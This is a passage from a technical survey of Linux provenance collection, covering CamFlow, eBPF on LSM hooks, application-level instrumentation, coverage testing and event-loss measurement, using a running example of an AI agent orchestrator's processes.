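The sources disagree about whether CamFlow is still maintained. A September 2026 copy of its website calls it "actively maintained" but adds that it is an academic project with limited resources for testing. The site offers ready-made packages only for Fedora. Houssel and colleagues classify CamFlow as unmaintained. They ran it on Fedora 35, released in 2021, because the patched kernels they needed targeted that version.

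Until a new user finds a CamFlow build for a kernel that still receives security updates, they should probably side with Houssel and colleagues. Long-term support for Linux 5.15, the series that the 2021 patch targets, ends in December 2026. CamFlow has a milder form of the problem it was meant to solve, since its completeness depends on changes that someone has to port to each new kernel version.

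### eBPF programs on LSM hooks

Since Linux 5.7, privileged users have been able to attach eBPF programs to LSM hooks, so a collector can use the hooks without a custom kernel if the distribution has enabled the feature. The eBPF program receives the kernel's own objects after the kernel has copied in any arguments from the monitored process's memory. It can read the process ID, user and other details from these objects.

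An eBPF program can also attach its own data to processes and inodes, much as CamFlow does. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a provenance monitor for AI agents, uses this to mark processes and files that descend from an agent's activity. The kernel deletes the data together with the process or inode. On older kernels, the monitor instead uses a table indexed by process number and has to remove old entries before Linux reuses their numbers.

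eBPF programs can attach only to hooks that exist, so a standard kernel's remaining gaps affect them too. A collector could cover tee and the message-queue calls with tracepoints, but would then have to combine two kinds of record.

Administrators often want records for only one container. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of files and the network. Container software normally puts each container into its own control group, or cgroup, which the kernel uses to manage processes as a group. A collector can run its eBPF program for every event on the machine and check the cgroup each time, or it can collect everything and filter the records later. Both approaches waste processing time on events from outside the container.

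saBPF, a research system from 2021 whose developers included CamFlow's Thomas Pasquier, let users attach an eBPF program on an LSM hook directly to a cgroup. The program then ran only for processes in that container. The developers used saBPF to build a provenance system called ProvBPF, and *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a literature review, also describes an intrusion detector and a lightweight access-control system built on saBPF. It required a patched kernel, but Linux 6.0 added a similar way to attach programs to cgroups, so new collectors no longer need saBPF for this purpose.

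In the running example, an administrator could put the orchestrator in a container and capture events only from processes 4100, 4101 and 4102. The subagents would still share a cgroup. If the tool executor ran each subagent's commands in a separate container, the cgroup would show which subagent's container a command came from, but it wouldn't show which subagent was responsible for the file that process 4100 reads itself.

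### Approval is not success

Houssel and colleagues recommend eBPF programs on LSM hooks as the best basis for provenance. One reason is that a single program, placed to run last, captures both the details of an operation and the verdict of the access checks. The other types of eBPF program must be attached at both entry and exit to do this. However, an LSM hook can't show whether an approved operation succeeded. In Georget and colleagues' outline of a system call, the hooks come before the operation, and the operation can still fail after every module has approved it.

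A Linux Security Module hook can run during an operation that later fails, such as process creation. The kernel's `copy_process` function, which carries out most of fork and clone, calls the `task_alloc` hook before setting up the child's memory and open files, giving it a process number and checking the cgroup's limit on the number of processes. If any of these steps fails, the kernel discards the unfinished child and returns an error to the parent, but a collector that treats `task_alloc` as proof of a new process has already added the child to its graph.

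The hook also runs too early to record the child's process number, because the kernel hasn't assigned it yet. A collector could record that process 4101 was creating a child, but would need a later event to learn that the child was 4102. The task_free hook doesn't solve the problem of failed creations, because it also runs when the kernel cleans up after a process that ended normally.

Reads have the same weakness. If a program attempts a non-blocking read from an empty pipe, the file_permission hook can approve the read and the call can still return without any data. CamFlow's edges include a field called "allowed", which records the verdict but not how many bytes moved.

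Cui and colleagues instead put their probes on the return side of file operations. Agent-Warden records a read or write only if the kernel reports that it transferred at least one byte, and a rename only if the call returned zero. For new processes, it uses the kernel event sched_process_fork, which occurs after the kernel has created the child. This keeps failed operations out of the graph, but it also discards denied attempts, which an investigator may want to see.

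A collector can combine the two methods by using the LSM hook to identify the object and record the verdict, and a later event on the same thread to record the result. It then has to match the two records and needs more than one attachment per operation.

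## Instrumenting applications and libraries

Instrumenting a program means adding code that records what the program does while it runs. Developers can write this code into an application themselves, or a tool can insert it into a compiled program or library. Provenance researchers usually instrument programs to address dependence explosion, which system-call capture and kernel hooks cannot prevent.

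### Dependence explosion in numbers

Suppose a server process reads a request, writes the reply and then reads the next request, until it has handled 100. The kernel sees 100 reads and 100 writes, but not which request each reply answers. A conservative graph therefore links each reply to every request read so far. The first reply gets one link, the second gets two, and so on:

1 + 2 + ... + 100 = (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050

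Only 100 of these links are real, so 98% are false. After 1,000 requests there would be 500,500 links, of which 1,000 are real. CamFlow's version numbers don't remove the false links, because they only prevent links from an output to later inputs, and all the false links here point to earlier ones. A server that reads all 100 requests before it sends any replies would produce 10,000 links.

*Lprov* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who visits ten websites in Firefox and downloads malware from one of them. A graph that treats Firefox as a single process shows all ten sites as possible sources, so the investigator has nine false leads.

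One solution is taint tracking, which labels data as it enters a program and follows the labels through each processor instruction. It requires no work from the program's developers, but it is usually too slow for production. It can also miss a dependency when data influences a result without being copied into it, for example when a program uses a value to look up another value in a table. The techniques below add less overhead because they record or infer how the program divides its work.

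### Programs that report their own provenance

PASSv2, the second version of the PASS prototype, lets a program send provenance records to the kernel, which combines them with what it observes. In *Layering in Provenance Systems* (2009), Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues describe an interface with six calls:

| Call | Purpose |
|---|---|
| pass_read | Returns data together with the identifier and version of the file it came from |
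| pass_write | Writes data together with records that describe it |
| pass_mkobj | Creates an object that has no file, such as a browser session |
| pass_reviveobj | Finds such an object again after the program has closed it |
| pass_freeze | Requests a new version of an object, to avoid a loop in the graph |
| pass_sync | Saves an object's provenance even if no stored file descends from it |

The PASSv2 team added these calls to a text-based web browser called links. The modified browser records a download as follows:

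1. When the user starts a session, the browser calls pass_mkobj to create an object for it.
2. Each time the user visits a page, the browser adds a record that connects the session to the page's address.
3. When the user downloads a file, the browser prepares three more records. They contain a link from the file to the session, the file's own web address, and the address of the page the user was viewing.
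4. The browser replaces its ordinary write with a pass_write, which sends the data and the three records to the kernel together.

PASSv2 writes the records to disk before the data, so a crash can't leave a file without its provenance. The records stay connected to the file if someone renames or copies it, while a browser's own download history usually loses that connection. In the Firefox example, an investigator with these records could trace the malware directly to the right website.

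The evidence that PASSv2 removes false links comes from case studies. A group at Iowa State University had XML files of data from about 400 experiments on how cracks heat up under vibration. A Python script read all the files to decide which ones to plot, so PASSv2 on its own linked every plot to every file. A colleague had written wrappers that recorded the inputs and outputs of the script's functions, which showed which data the script plotted. Connecting the wrappers to PASSv2 gave the group the correct inputs and the history of the files those inputs came from. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues do not count the false links this removed.

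The PASSv2 evaluation measured running time for five workloads on a local disk. The slowdown ranged from 0.7% for a protein search to 23.1% for applying a long series of source-code patches. These figures mostly reflect the overhead of PASSv2's kernel capture, because only one workload included a program that reported its own provenance. That workload, which ran the scientific workflow engine Kepler, slowed by 1.4%. Kepler spent most of its time computing, so the result is a poor guide to programs that read and write constantly.

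The work required of developers varied a lot. Kepler already had an interface for recording events, so the team only had to translate its events into PASSv2 calls and change the routines that handled files. Firefox was much harder. Its user-interface modules hold the information about page loads and bookmarks, but other modules write the files, and connecting them required substantial changes to both.

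### Intercepting library functions

Most programs open files through the C library rather than by making system calls themselves. A collector can therefore put its own code between the program and the library, a technique called interposition. OPUS, a system from the University of Cambridge, works this way and needs no changes to the program. Balakrishnan, Bytheway and colleagues, in *OPUS* (2013), describe a design based on LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that tells the dynamic linker to load a chosen library before the others:

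1. The program starts, and the linker loads the OPUS library first.
2. The program calls a function such as `open`. The linker has connected that name to OPUS's version of the function.
3. OPUS's version calls the real `open` in the C library and records the call.
4. It returns the result to the program, which continues as usual.

A separate background process receives the records, puts them in order and builds the graph. OPUS keeps a program's handle on a file separate from the file itself, which helps when two programs use the same file. If one program deletes a file that another still has open, the second can keep writing to it without an error. OPUS attaches those writes to the second program's handle, because the name no longer leads to the file.

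Users can run OPUS without administrator privileges or a special kernel, but the maintenance work falls on its developers. They had to describe 180 C library functions to get coverage equivalent to 54 system calls, because the library offers several functions for the same job. After a year of building the system, Balakrishnan, Bytheway and colleagues (*Report From the CoalFace*, 2014) listed these variants among their main difficulties. They also had trouble keeping the intercepted functions' behaviour consistent with POSIX, the standard that defines them, and found it important to turn interception off when errors occurred. Sohan, one of the developers, claims that the performance overhead is negligible, but this is not a measured result.

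Interposition doesn't solve dependence explosion by itself. If OPUS traced the server above, it would record 100 reads and 100 writes in one process, just as the kernel does. It can also record context from inside the program, such as the chain of functions that led to each call.

Lprov uses that context to find malicious libraries. It preloads a library that keeps a list of the library functions each thread is currently running. When the thread makes a system call, a kernel module copies the list into the log entry. Logging only at system calls keeps the log manageable, because programs can make far more library calls than system calls. Opening Firefox, visiting the New York Times homepage and clicking on the headline took more than 18.2 million library calls but only about 753,000 system calls.

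Lprov's developers tested it on a recreated attack in which a tampered library stole a user's private key through the ssh program. Since ssh normally reads the key and connects to a server, the attacker's server looked like any other in a process-level graph. Lprov's graph showed that the connection came from the start-up code of a library that should not have been contacting anyone. Across the tests, Lprov slowed programs by a geometric mean of 7.0%.

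### Splitting a process into units

A server's code usually contains a loop that waits for a request, handles it and then waits for the next one. BEEP, a system presented by Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, uses this loop to divide a process into "units" of work. It works on compiled programs and doesn't need their source code:

1. An engineer runs the program on sample inputs while BEEP observes it and identifies the main event-handling loop.
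2. BEEP modifies the compiled program so that it reports the start of each pass through the loop.
3. In normal use, the collector assigns every system call to the unit in which it occurred.
4. The graph links an output only to inputs from the same unit.

In the server example, each pass through the loop reads one request and writes one reply, so the graph has exactly the 100 real links. But in many servers, one part reads requests into a queue and another takes them out and replies, so a request and its reply belong to different units. BEEP therefore also records selected memory operations that show one unit using data left by another, and links the two.

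Lee and colleagues report significantly better accuracy with low overhead. However, the method works only if the program has a suitable loop and the training runs reveal it. In the stolen-key attack, BEEP could not separate the malicious connection from the normal ones, because the ssh client does one job and exits.

Loop iterations can also be too small to be useful. Someone investigating a browser wants to know what happened in one tab, which may involve thousands of events. MPI (Multiple Perspective attack Investigation) lets developers choose how to divide the program's execution. They mark the data structure in the source code that represents a task, such as a browser tab, and the program reports when it switches from one task to another. According to Inam and colleagues, this also works for programs without an event-handling loop. However, someone needs the source code and has to understand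 it well enough to find the right variables. Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues aim to automate that step in *autoMPI*.

The difference matters for process 4100 in the running example. Programs that use asynchronous tasks typically have a loop that runs each task until it has to wait, then moves on to another. If BEEP used that loop, it would split each subagent's work into many small units and have to reconnect them through memory. MPI would suit this program better if its developers marked the object that represents a subagent.

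### Reusing the program's own log lines

Many programs already write a log line for each request they handle, and a collector can use those lines to find the units. OmegaLog does this by analysing the compiled program to find where it writes log messages. If a server's loop always writes "request received" near the beginning and "reply sent" near the end, the collector can combine the program's log with the kernel's records and treat the system calls between those two messages as one unit.

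OmegaLog needs neither source code nor changes to the program, a trend that Inam and colleagues consider promising. But it works only for programs that log suitable messages in suitable places. If an administrator sets the server to log only errors, the messages that mark the units may disappear. If several threads handle requests at the same time, the collector must also match each message to the right thread, or it will put one request's system calls into another's unit.

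Programs that don't write useful logs may still produce a recognisable pattern of system events. *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* applies this idea to Windows. It analyses a program's event-handling code to build a model of its behaviour, then uses the model to divide the Windows event log into units.

CamFlow also accepts application records in two ways. In one, a program calls an interface to attach its own provenance to a kernel object, such as a file or socket, for which it has an open descriptor. CamFlow connects the new records to the object's current version. Pasquier and colleagues guarantee that this connection won't create a loop in the graph, but the application must avoid loops among its own records.

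The other way is a pseudofile, a name in the filesystem that leads to kernel code instead of stored data. An administrator can make the Apache web server write its error log there by changing one line of its configuration:

```
ErrorLog "/sys/kernel/security/provenance/log"
```

CamFlow then turns each log line into a node containing the message's text, and attaches the node to the version of the process that wrote it. Someone reading the graph can then see that a particular exchange over a socket was a client's request and the server's response. This is far less work than rewriting Apache to report its own provenance. However, CamFlow doesn't interpret the text or use it to remove false links. In the server example, all 5,050 links would remain, though the log messages might help an analyst or another program identify the real ones.

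### Spans

Most developers who instrument applications do it to find slow or failing requests, and they use spans. A span is a record of one timed operation, such as handling a web request or querying a database. It contains identifiers for itself, the operation that called it (its parent) and the whole trace. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project, provides tracing libraries for most major programming languages.

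Suppose a web service receives a request for a sales summary and calls the function `summarise_sales`, which gets exchange rates from a service on another machine. The spans would be created like this:

1. The web service starts span 1 and a new trace. The span has no parent.
2. `summarise_sales` starts span 2, with span 1 as its parent.
3. When the function contacts the exchange-rate service, the tracing library adds the trace identifier and the number 2 to the request's headers.
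4. The exchange-rate service reads the headers and starts span 3, with span 2 as its parent.
5. As each span ends, the program that created it sends it to a collector, which rebuilds the tree from the parent identifiers.

```
span 1  handle web request       parent: none
span 2  summarise_sales          parent: 1
span 3  look up exchange rates   parent: 2
```

(Real identifiers are long random numbers, so that services can create them independently without clashes.)

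Only the identifiers travel with the request, while the records go straight to the collector. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues noticed that this allows X-Trace, an earlier research system for diagnosing network applications, to have a much smaller interface between layers than PASSv2, which has to carry the provenance along with the data. A service that passes on two identifiers doesn't need to interpret its caller's records.

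Spans can also separate jobs that share a thread. The tracing library stores the current span's identifier with the asynchronous task, so when the program switches tasks, the current span changes too. An orchestrator could use this to distinguish subagent A's work from subagent B's within process 4100, which the kernel cannot do.

A tree of spans holds less information than a provenance graph because its parent links show which operation called another, but not which data an output came from. If a span reads two files and returns a figure, the trace won't show which file the figure came from unless a developer has recorded it. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to find out why a website is slow, but it may leave out the request that caused the damage, which an investigator needs.

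### How application capture fails

The most common gap is a child process without instrumentation. In the running example, the tool executor could create a span for the command `python3 build_report.py`, but the write to report.csv happens two processes further down, in a script that may not be instrumented. To link that write to the span, the script would need its own tracing code, and the tool executor would need to pass it the parent identifier, perhaps through an environment variable. LD_PRELOAD also relies on an environment variable. Children normally inherit it, but a program can start a child with a clean environment, and the linker restricts preloading for programs that run with extra privileges.

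Some programs don't use the shared library. A statically linked program contains its own copies of the library functions, so the linker has nothing to redirect. OPUS's designers planned to handle such programs later by modifying them as they load. Programs written in Go usually make their system calls directly on Linux, and malware can do the same in any language. Lprov has the same limitation because it also depends on the linker to connect names to functions.

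Instrumentation also has to be updated as the software it observes changes. PASSv2 originally had no way to return to an object after a program had closed it, so the team had to add pass_reviveobj for Firefox, which saves its sessions and restores them after a restart. Its Python wrappers recorded function calls but lost track of data that passed through built-in operators such as addition, and the team concluded that a full solution would mean modifying the interpreter. A new release of a program might restructure its event loop, and someone would then have to repeat the analysis that a unit-based collector relies on. An organisation that instruments applications has to keep up with every program it cares about, while CamFlow's maintainers have only one kernel to follow.

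A program can also misreport its own activity, through a bug or because an attacker controls it. *Towards Secure User-space Provenance Capture* (Balakrishnan, Bytheway and colleagues, 2016) points out that interposition code runs with the same privileges and in the same memory as the program it watches, so an untrustworthy program can avoid or falsify the record. In a unit-based system, a compromised program can also misreport where its units begin and end, and so separate a malicious output from the input that caused it. The unit-based graph is then more dangerous than a process-level one, because the process-level graph would include the true link among the false ones.

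Access controls only partly solve this problem. CamFlow restricts its pseudofile to programs with a particular audit privilege, and LPM requires attestation (evidence of which software is sending the records). These measures can keep out impostors, but they cannot verify that what an approved program reports is true.

### What only the program knows

The argument for accepting these weaknesses is that often only the application has information about an operation's purpose. More thorough kernel capture can't record this information because the kernel never receives it.

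The Iowa State group upgraded the Python libraries on one machine, which introduced a bug into a routine that estimated temperatures, and then needed to find out which results were wrong. PASSv2 could identify every output produced with the new library, but many of those might never have used the faulty routine. The Python wrappers recorded which outputs had used the routine, but not which version of the library was installed at the time. The group needed both records, because the wrong results were the outputs that appeared in both sets.

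Combining the two also limits the damage from a program that reports false provenance. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues point out that malware may take over a browser and corrupt its record of a download, but it would also have to compromise the operating system to hide that it was ever on the machine.

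## Measuring coverage, event loss and overhead

A collector can miss an event because its developers didn't build it to record that kind of event, or because events arrived faster than it could record them. Testing one system call at a time reveals the first problem, and testing tens of thousands in quick succession reveals the second. Both problems distort overhead figures, because a collector that records fewer events can run faster.

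### One rename, three graphs

*ProvMark* (Chan, Cheney and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that works out what a collector adds to its graph for a particular system call. This is difficult because even a tiny program has to start, load its libraries and perhaps open a file before it makes the call, and the collector records all of that too.

ProvMark therefore builds two versions of each test program that differ only in the call. To test close, for example, both versions open a file called test.txt, but only one closes it. ProvMark then does the following:

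1. It runs each version several times under the collector and converts the graphs to a common format.
2. For each version, it discards any graph whose shape matches no other, then picks two graphs of the same shape.
3. It removes the details that differ between those two graphs, such as timestamps.
4. It finds the graph of the version without the call inside the graph of the version with it, and subtracts one from the other.

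Whatever remains is the collector's record of the call. If nothing remains, the collector probably missed it.

Chan and colleagues tested SPADE, which reads system calls from Linux Audit, OPUS, which intercepts library functions, and CamFlow, which uses LSM hooks. When a program renamed a file, the three collectors produced quite different graphs:

- SPADE added two nodes, for the old and new names, and connected them to each other and to the process.
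- OPUS added about a dozen nodes, including one for the call itself and others for the two names.
- CamFlow added the new path and connected it to the file. The old path did not appear in the result.

The developers of each collector consider its graph correct, and PROV doesn't specify how to represent operating-system events. To find out which process renamed a file, an analyst would have to write a different query for each collector. With CamFlow, the analyst would also have to get the old name from an earlier part of the graph.

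The tests covered 44 system calls, with each collector on its default settings. SPADE recorded 30 of them, OPUS 31 and CamFlow 32, which makes them look almost equivalent. But only 20 calls appear in all three sets of results. Here are some of the differences:

| System call | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| read and write | Yes | No | Yes |
| clone | Yes | No | Yes |
| pipe | No | Yes | No |
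| dup, which duplicates a descriptor | No | Yes | No |
| symlink, which creates a symbolic link | Yes | Yes | No |
| chown, which changes a file's owner | No | Yes | Yes |
| tee | No | No | Yes |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. SPADE adds nothing to the graph for dup, but the duplicated descriptor can still affect how SPADE records later calls. OPUS leaves out reads and writes by default, so anyone who wants to follow data through a program has to change its settings. ProvMark itself causes a few of the misses. For instance, it can't detect exit because both versions of the test program exit.

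A call marked "yes" can also be recorded incompletely. For vfork, a variant of fork, SPADE's graph contained the parent and child processes but not the link between them, which an investigator would need. Audit reports a call only when it returns, and vfork suspends the parent while the child starts running, so SPADE receives the child's own calls before the vfork that created it.

Chan and colleagues also describe a test in which a user without the necessary privileges tries to overwrite the system's password file by renaming another file. SPADE recorded nothing, because its default rules make Audit report only successful calls, and CamFlow recorded nothing either. OPUS produced the same graph as for a successful rename, but with a return value of -1 instead of 0, so a query that ignores the return value would report the failed attempt as a successful rename.

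Running all the tests takes a few hours, which is reasonable after an upgrade or a change of settings. One such test showed that a SPADE filter meant to merge repeated reads and writes did nothing, because the filter and the rest of SPADE used different names for the same property.

However, ProvMark can handle only short programs that behave the same way every time. It also discards inconsistent runs, so a collector that occasionally drops an event could still pass.

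Lim, Stelea and colleagues, who developed saBPF, checked coverage another way in *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*. They analysed the kernel's code to find the LSM hooks that each system call can trigger, and worked out what graph their collector, ProvBPF, should produce. They then ran test programs and compared the real graphs with the predicted ones by eye. This method gives the tester an expected graph, which ProvMark doesn't, but someone has to repeat the analysis when the kernel changes.

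### What it costs to attach a program

An eBPF collector's overhead depends partly on how the kernel calls its programs. Each time a tracepoint fires, the kernel's dispatcher copies the arguments into a record, which adds a little overhead.

A kprobe can attach to nearly any kernel function, but it is relatively slow. The kernel replaces an instruction in the function with one that causes an interrupt, so the processor has to stop, run the eBPF program and then resume.

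The kernel attaches newer "tracing" programs by replacing an instruction that does nothing, as it does for tracepoints. Here, though, the new instruction calls a trampoline, a short piece of code generated for that function and program. The trampoline passes the arguments directly to the program, without the dispatcher's copying. LSM programs also use a trampoline, but the call first goes through the LSM framework.

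Houssel and colleagues compared these methods on a 24-core machine running Linux 6.1. Their network test made 50,000 web connections, their file test created 50,000 files with postmark (a benchmark that imitates a mail server), and their process test ran the echo command 50,000 times. They measured overhead as the increase in processor time and averaged it over ten runs:

| Where and how the program attaches | Network | File | Process |
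|---|---|---|---|
| System-call entry, tracing | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| System-call entry, tracepoint | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| System-call entry, kprobe | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| LSM hook, tracing, without verdict | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| LSM hook, tracing, with verdict | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
| LSM hook, kprobe, without verdict | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |
| LSM hook, kprobe, with verdict | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |
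| LSM hook, LSM program, with verdict | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

Tracing programs have the lowest overhead unless the collector has to record the security modules' verdict. A tracing program at an LSM hook runs before the modules reach that verdict, so recording it takes a second program that runs when they return. In the process test, adding the second program raised the overhead from 1.04% to 2.04%. An LSM program placed last in the list can record the verdict by itself, with an overhead of 1.13%.

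The file test also shows that attaching to a more specific hook reduces the number of events to process. The LSM hook for new files ran 50,000 times, once for each file. The system-call programs had to examine 100,000 opens to find the same 50,000 creations, because the benchmark later reopened each file for reading. Capturing the exits as well would double the count to 200,000 events.

These results support LSM programs, but their advantage is smaller than it looks. For process creation, Houssel and colleagues used the task_alloc hook, which runs too early to confirm that the child exists. Confirming that would require attaching to a later event as well, and the table doesn't include that overhead. A full provenance collector would also do more work than the test programs, which recorded only a few basic fields, such as the process number, the user and the program's name.

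The work done at a hook can take far longer than the call that starts it. Lim and colleagues timed the call alone by attaching empty programs to four network hooks. Calling a standard eBPF program took roughly 10 times as long as calling a built-in security module, and calling one through saBPF took roughly 15 times as long. But SELinux's access decision at one of those hooks took 2,000 times as long as the built-in call.

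The number of hook calls can also vary for the same system call, because opening a file requires more permission checks the deeper it is in the directory tree. If report.csv is five directories deep, a collector that records all these checks runs at least six times when the file is opened. A benchmark with files near the top of the tree will understate such a collector's overhead in practice.

### Filtering for one container

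Houssel and colleagues also measured the cost of recording only one container. They ran two containers with the same workload, captured one of them, and compared three places to filter out the other's events:

| Where the LSM collector filters | Network | File | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program, by attaching it to a cgroup | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| Inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
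| After the program, in an ordinary process | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |

Filtering afterwards adds the most overhead because the collector also writes twice as many records. The second container changes the machine's workload, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

Cgroup attachment reduced overhead greatly in the process test but only modestly in the file test, where most of the overhead came from events the collector was meant to record. The reduction would presumably be larger on a host with dozens of other containers. Even with only two others, an LSM program attached to the cgroup added less overhead in every test than a tracing program with an internal filter.

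### The witness-event test

None of these overhead figures means much unless the collector actually recorded the events. The simplest way to find out is to generate a known number of events of one kind, called witness events, and count how many appear in the output:

loss = (1 − recorded / expected) × 100

Suppose a script creates 50,000 processes and the collector records 4,500 of them. The loss is (1 − 4,500 / 50,000) × 100 = 91%.

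One way to get event loss wrong is to count the logged records too soon. When Sekar and colleagues stopped a postmark run at a random moment, CamFlow still had about 435,000 records in memory, and Audit had about 79,000. A tester who counted immediately would treat all of these as lost, so it's better to wait until the log stops growing.

The second is to choose an event that the collector merges with others. ProvBPF, for example, combines consecutive reads of the same file by the same process into one edge. If a program made 1,000 reads and the graph contained one edge, the formula would give a loss of 99.9%, even though the graph correctly showed where the data went. Process and file creations are better choices because each should produce a new node.

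The third mistake is to confuse a gap in coverage with event loss. If a collector never records symbolic links, a test that uses them will show 100% loss at any speed. A slow run with a few events should come first. The collector is losing any events that appear in the slow run but not in the fast one.

The result also applies only to the witness event. A collector may drop reads and writes while keeping every process creation, or the reverse.

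### Complete collectors under load

Houssel and colleagues ran this test on five open-source provenance systems, using the same three workloads and each system's default settings. Each system ran in its own Fedora 35 virtual machine.

eAudit lost no witness events in any workload. Its overhead was 5.9% in the network test and 12% in the file test. This is important support for the claims of eAudit's developers, because it comes from a different team. However, these figures leave out the later work of turning its stream of calls into a graph.

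The four systems that build graphs lost 90% to 100% of the witness events in most workloads. SPADE lost 91% to 99% and had the highest overhead in the process test, at 13.4%. ConProv, a collector designed for containers, lost more than 97% even though it monitors only nine places in the kernel.

CamFlow lost about 95% of the witness events in both the network and file tests, but none in the process test. Its overhead was 55% in the network test and 45% in the file test. Its graph from the file test still contained 192,000 nodes and 272,000 edges after a 96% loss, partly because CamFlow uses separate nodes for a file, its inode and its path. A large graph is therefore poor evidence that a collector lost few events.

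Sekar and colleagues provide evidence that the bottleneck in CamFlow is camflowd, the ordinary process that writes its log, rather than the LSM hooks. In their tests, the hooks produced records faster than camflowd could write them, and CamFlow began to drop records when camflowd was using all the processor time it could get. When they inserted pauses to slow the benchmarks down, camflowd could keep up only once the process benchmark was running at an eighth of its normal speed and postmark at a sixteenth.

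Record size probably explains much of this. A three-minute postmark run produced 41 GB of output from CamFlow, 26 GB from Audit and 9 GB from Sysdig, an open-source monitoring tool. Sekar and colleagues had all three write text, although CamFlow also has a compact binary format. In another experiment, they padded eAudit's records. With 128 extra bytes per record and a workload on all 12 cores, eAudit's overhead jumped and it began to lose data.

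A collector on LSM hooks might therefore do much better if it wrote small records and built the graph later, as eAudit's users have to. This is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

Houssel and colleagues found no loss when CamFlow recorded process creation, but Sekar and colleagues saw it drop records in a very similar benchmark until they slowed the benchmark down. The two teams used different machines, and the second counted exec calls instead of clones. Loss depends on the machine and workload, so an organisation needs to run the test on its own machines and workloads.

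Event loss also depends heavily on the workload. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, Sysdig recorded nearly all events during a Linux kernel compile, which takes a lot of computation but makes relatively few system calls. On some of the other workloads, it lost over 95% of events. A collector that works well on a build server may therefore lose too many events to be useful on a busy file server.

Most provenance-based detection systems in industry rely on one of three open-source collectors: Sysdig, Audit or LTTng, a Linux tracing tool. *Are we there yet?* (2023), an industrial study by Feng Dong and colleagues, therefore measured all three and found that each slowed programs down. It also measured their memory use in the kernel and in ordinary processes, which matters because a larger buffer can delay event loss but leaves less memory for everything else.

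There is less evidence for comparing these systems with collectors that run outside the kernel. Houssel and colleagues left strace and Alastor out of their benchmark because they didn't think such tools could meet the requirements for security work. The overheads given earlier for Alastor and Lprov come from their own developers, who used different workloads. ProvMark's tests included OPUS, but the recording times include deliberate pauses, and Chan and colleagues warn against using those times to compare collectors.

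### Why CamFlow's overhead ranges from 11% to 362%

In 2017, Pasquier and colleagues reported much lower overheads for CamFlow. Unpacking and compiling the Linux kernel each took 2% longer, and postmark took 11% longer. The Apache web server handled 12% fewer requests per second, and the Redis database handled up to 22% fewer. In 2018, a later version of CamFlow made postmark take up to 15% longer.

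The overhead on individual system calls varied much more. The stat call, which looks up a file's details, took twice as long with CamFlow, rising from 0.39 to 0.78 microseconds. An exec call took only 3% longer, but that added 9 microseconds. A program's total overhead therefore depends heavily on which calls it makes and how much computing it does between them.

Three teams have tested CamFlow with postmark, and their results look irreconcilable at first:

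| | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | CamFlow's developers | eAudit's developers | Houssel's team |
| Machine | Physical, 6 GiB of memory | Virtual, on a 2-core host | Virtual, running Fedora 35 |
| What they measured | Increase in running time | camflowd's processor time as a share of postmark's | Increase in processor time |
| Overhead | 11% | 362% | 45% |
| Events lost | Not reported | Below 10% in the overhead test | 96% |

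The 2024 team got 362% by slowing postmark down until CamFlow lost less than 10% of the events. At full speed, CamFlow lost about 66% of them, yet the measured increase in running time roughly matched the 2017 figure.

This doesn't prove that CamFlow lost events in 2017, when it ran on different hardware with an older kernel. But without a loss figure, the 11% can't be treated as the overhead of complete capture. On a machine with a spare core, a user would notice a slowdown of less than 362%, because camflowd can use that core without delaying postmark very much.

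The rise from 11% to 45% also doesn't show that CamFlow became four times slower, because the 2017 test ran 1.5 million transactions on files of up to 1 MB, while the 2026 test used 50,000 files of 512 KB. The 2017 tests of Apache and Redis also used a baseline in which CamFlow was installed but switched off, so they leave out any overhead from having it installed.

### How event loss breaks a chain

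Provenance depends on chains of events, so a small loss can do more damage than the percentage suggests. Suppose a collector loses each event with probability *p*, independently of the others. A chain of *n* links survives intact only if the collector records every one, which has a probability of

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% loss, a chain of ten links survives 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. Larger losses quickly make long chains unusable:

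| Event loss | Three links survive | Ten links survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 91% | 0.07% | Almost never |

In the running example, three links connect report.csv to the orchestrator. Process 4102 wrote the file, process 4101 created 4102, and process 4100 created 4101. If 91% of events were lost, an investigator could follow the whole chain in about one run in 1,400.

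Some links are more likely to survive event loss than others. If the Python script wrote the file in 20 separate calls, any one of the 20 records would be enough to connect it to the file. Even at a 91% loss, at least one would survive about 85% of the time (1 − 0.91²⁰). But a process is created only once, so there is no second record if the first is lost, which is a good reason to check process creation separately.

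Real losses also come in bursts, so the formula is only a rough guide. When a buffer is full, the collector drops records until there is room again. Suppose it loses 1% of the day's events, all during one busy minute. A ten-link chain at a quiet time would then always survive, rather than 90% of the time as in the table, but a chain within that minute would be lost completely.

A low average event loss offers little protection if attackers can choose when to act. Sekar and colleagues point out that attackers can wait for heavy load, or create it themselves with activity that looks harmless.

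Numbering the commands in the witness test would show whether the collector lost scattered events or bursts of several thousand in a row. If the script runs `/bin/echo 1` through `/bin/echo 50000`, each exec record should contain its own number, and the missing numbers identify the lost events. The script needs the full path because most shells have a built-in `echo`, which runs without an exec.

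## Recording an agent spawn at each of four layers

Process creation makes a good witness event because the kernel has a definite point at which a new process exists. No such point marks the start of a new agent instance, because a program has to set up a fresh context for a language model, give it a task and send the first request, and these steps can happen in different components or on different machines.

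In the running example, process creation is a misleading substitute for agent spawns. The orchestrator starts two subagents, A and B, and the kernel logs two new processes, 4101 and 4102. The counts match only by coincidence, because the new processes are a shell and a Python script, while both subagents run inside process 4100. A monitor that treated every new process as a spawn would report the right total but mistake the shell and the script for the subagents.

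### Agent spans in the orchestrator

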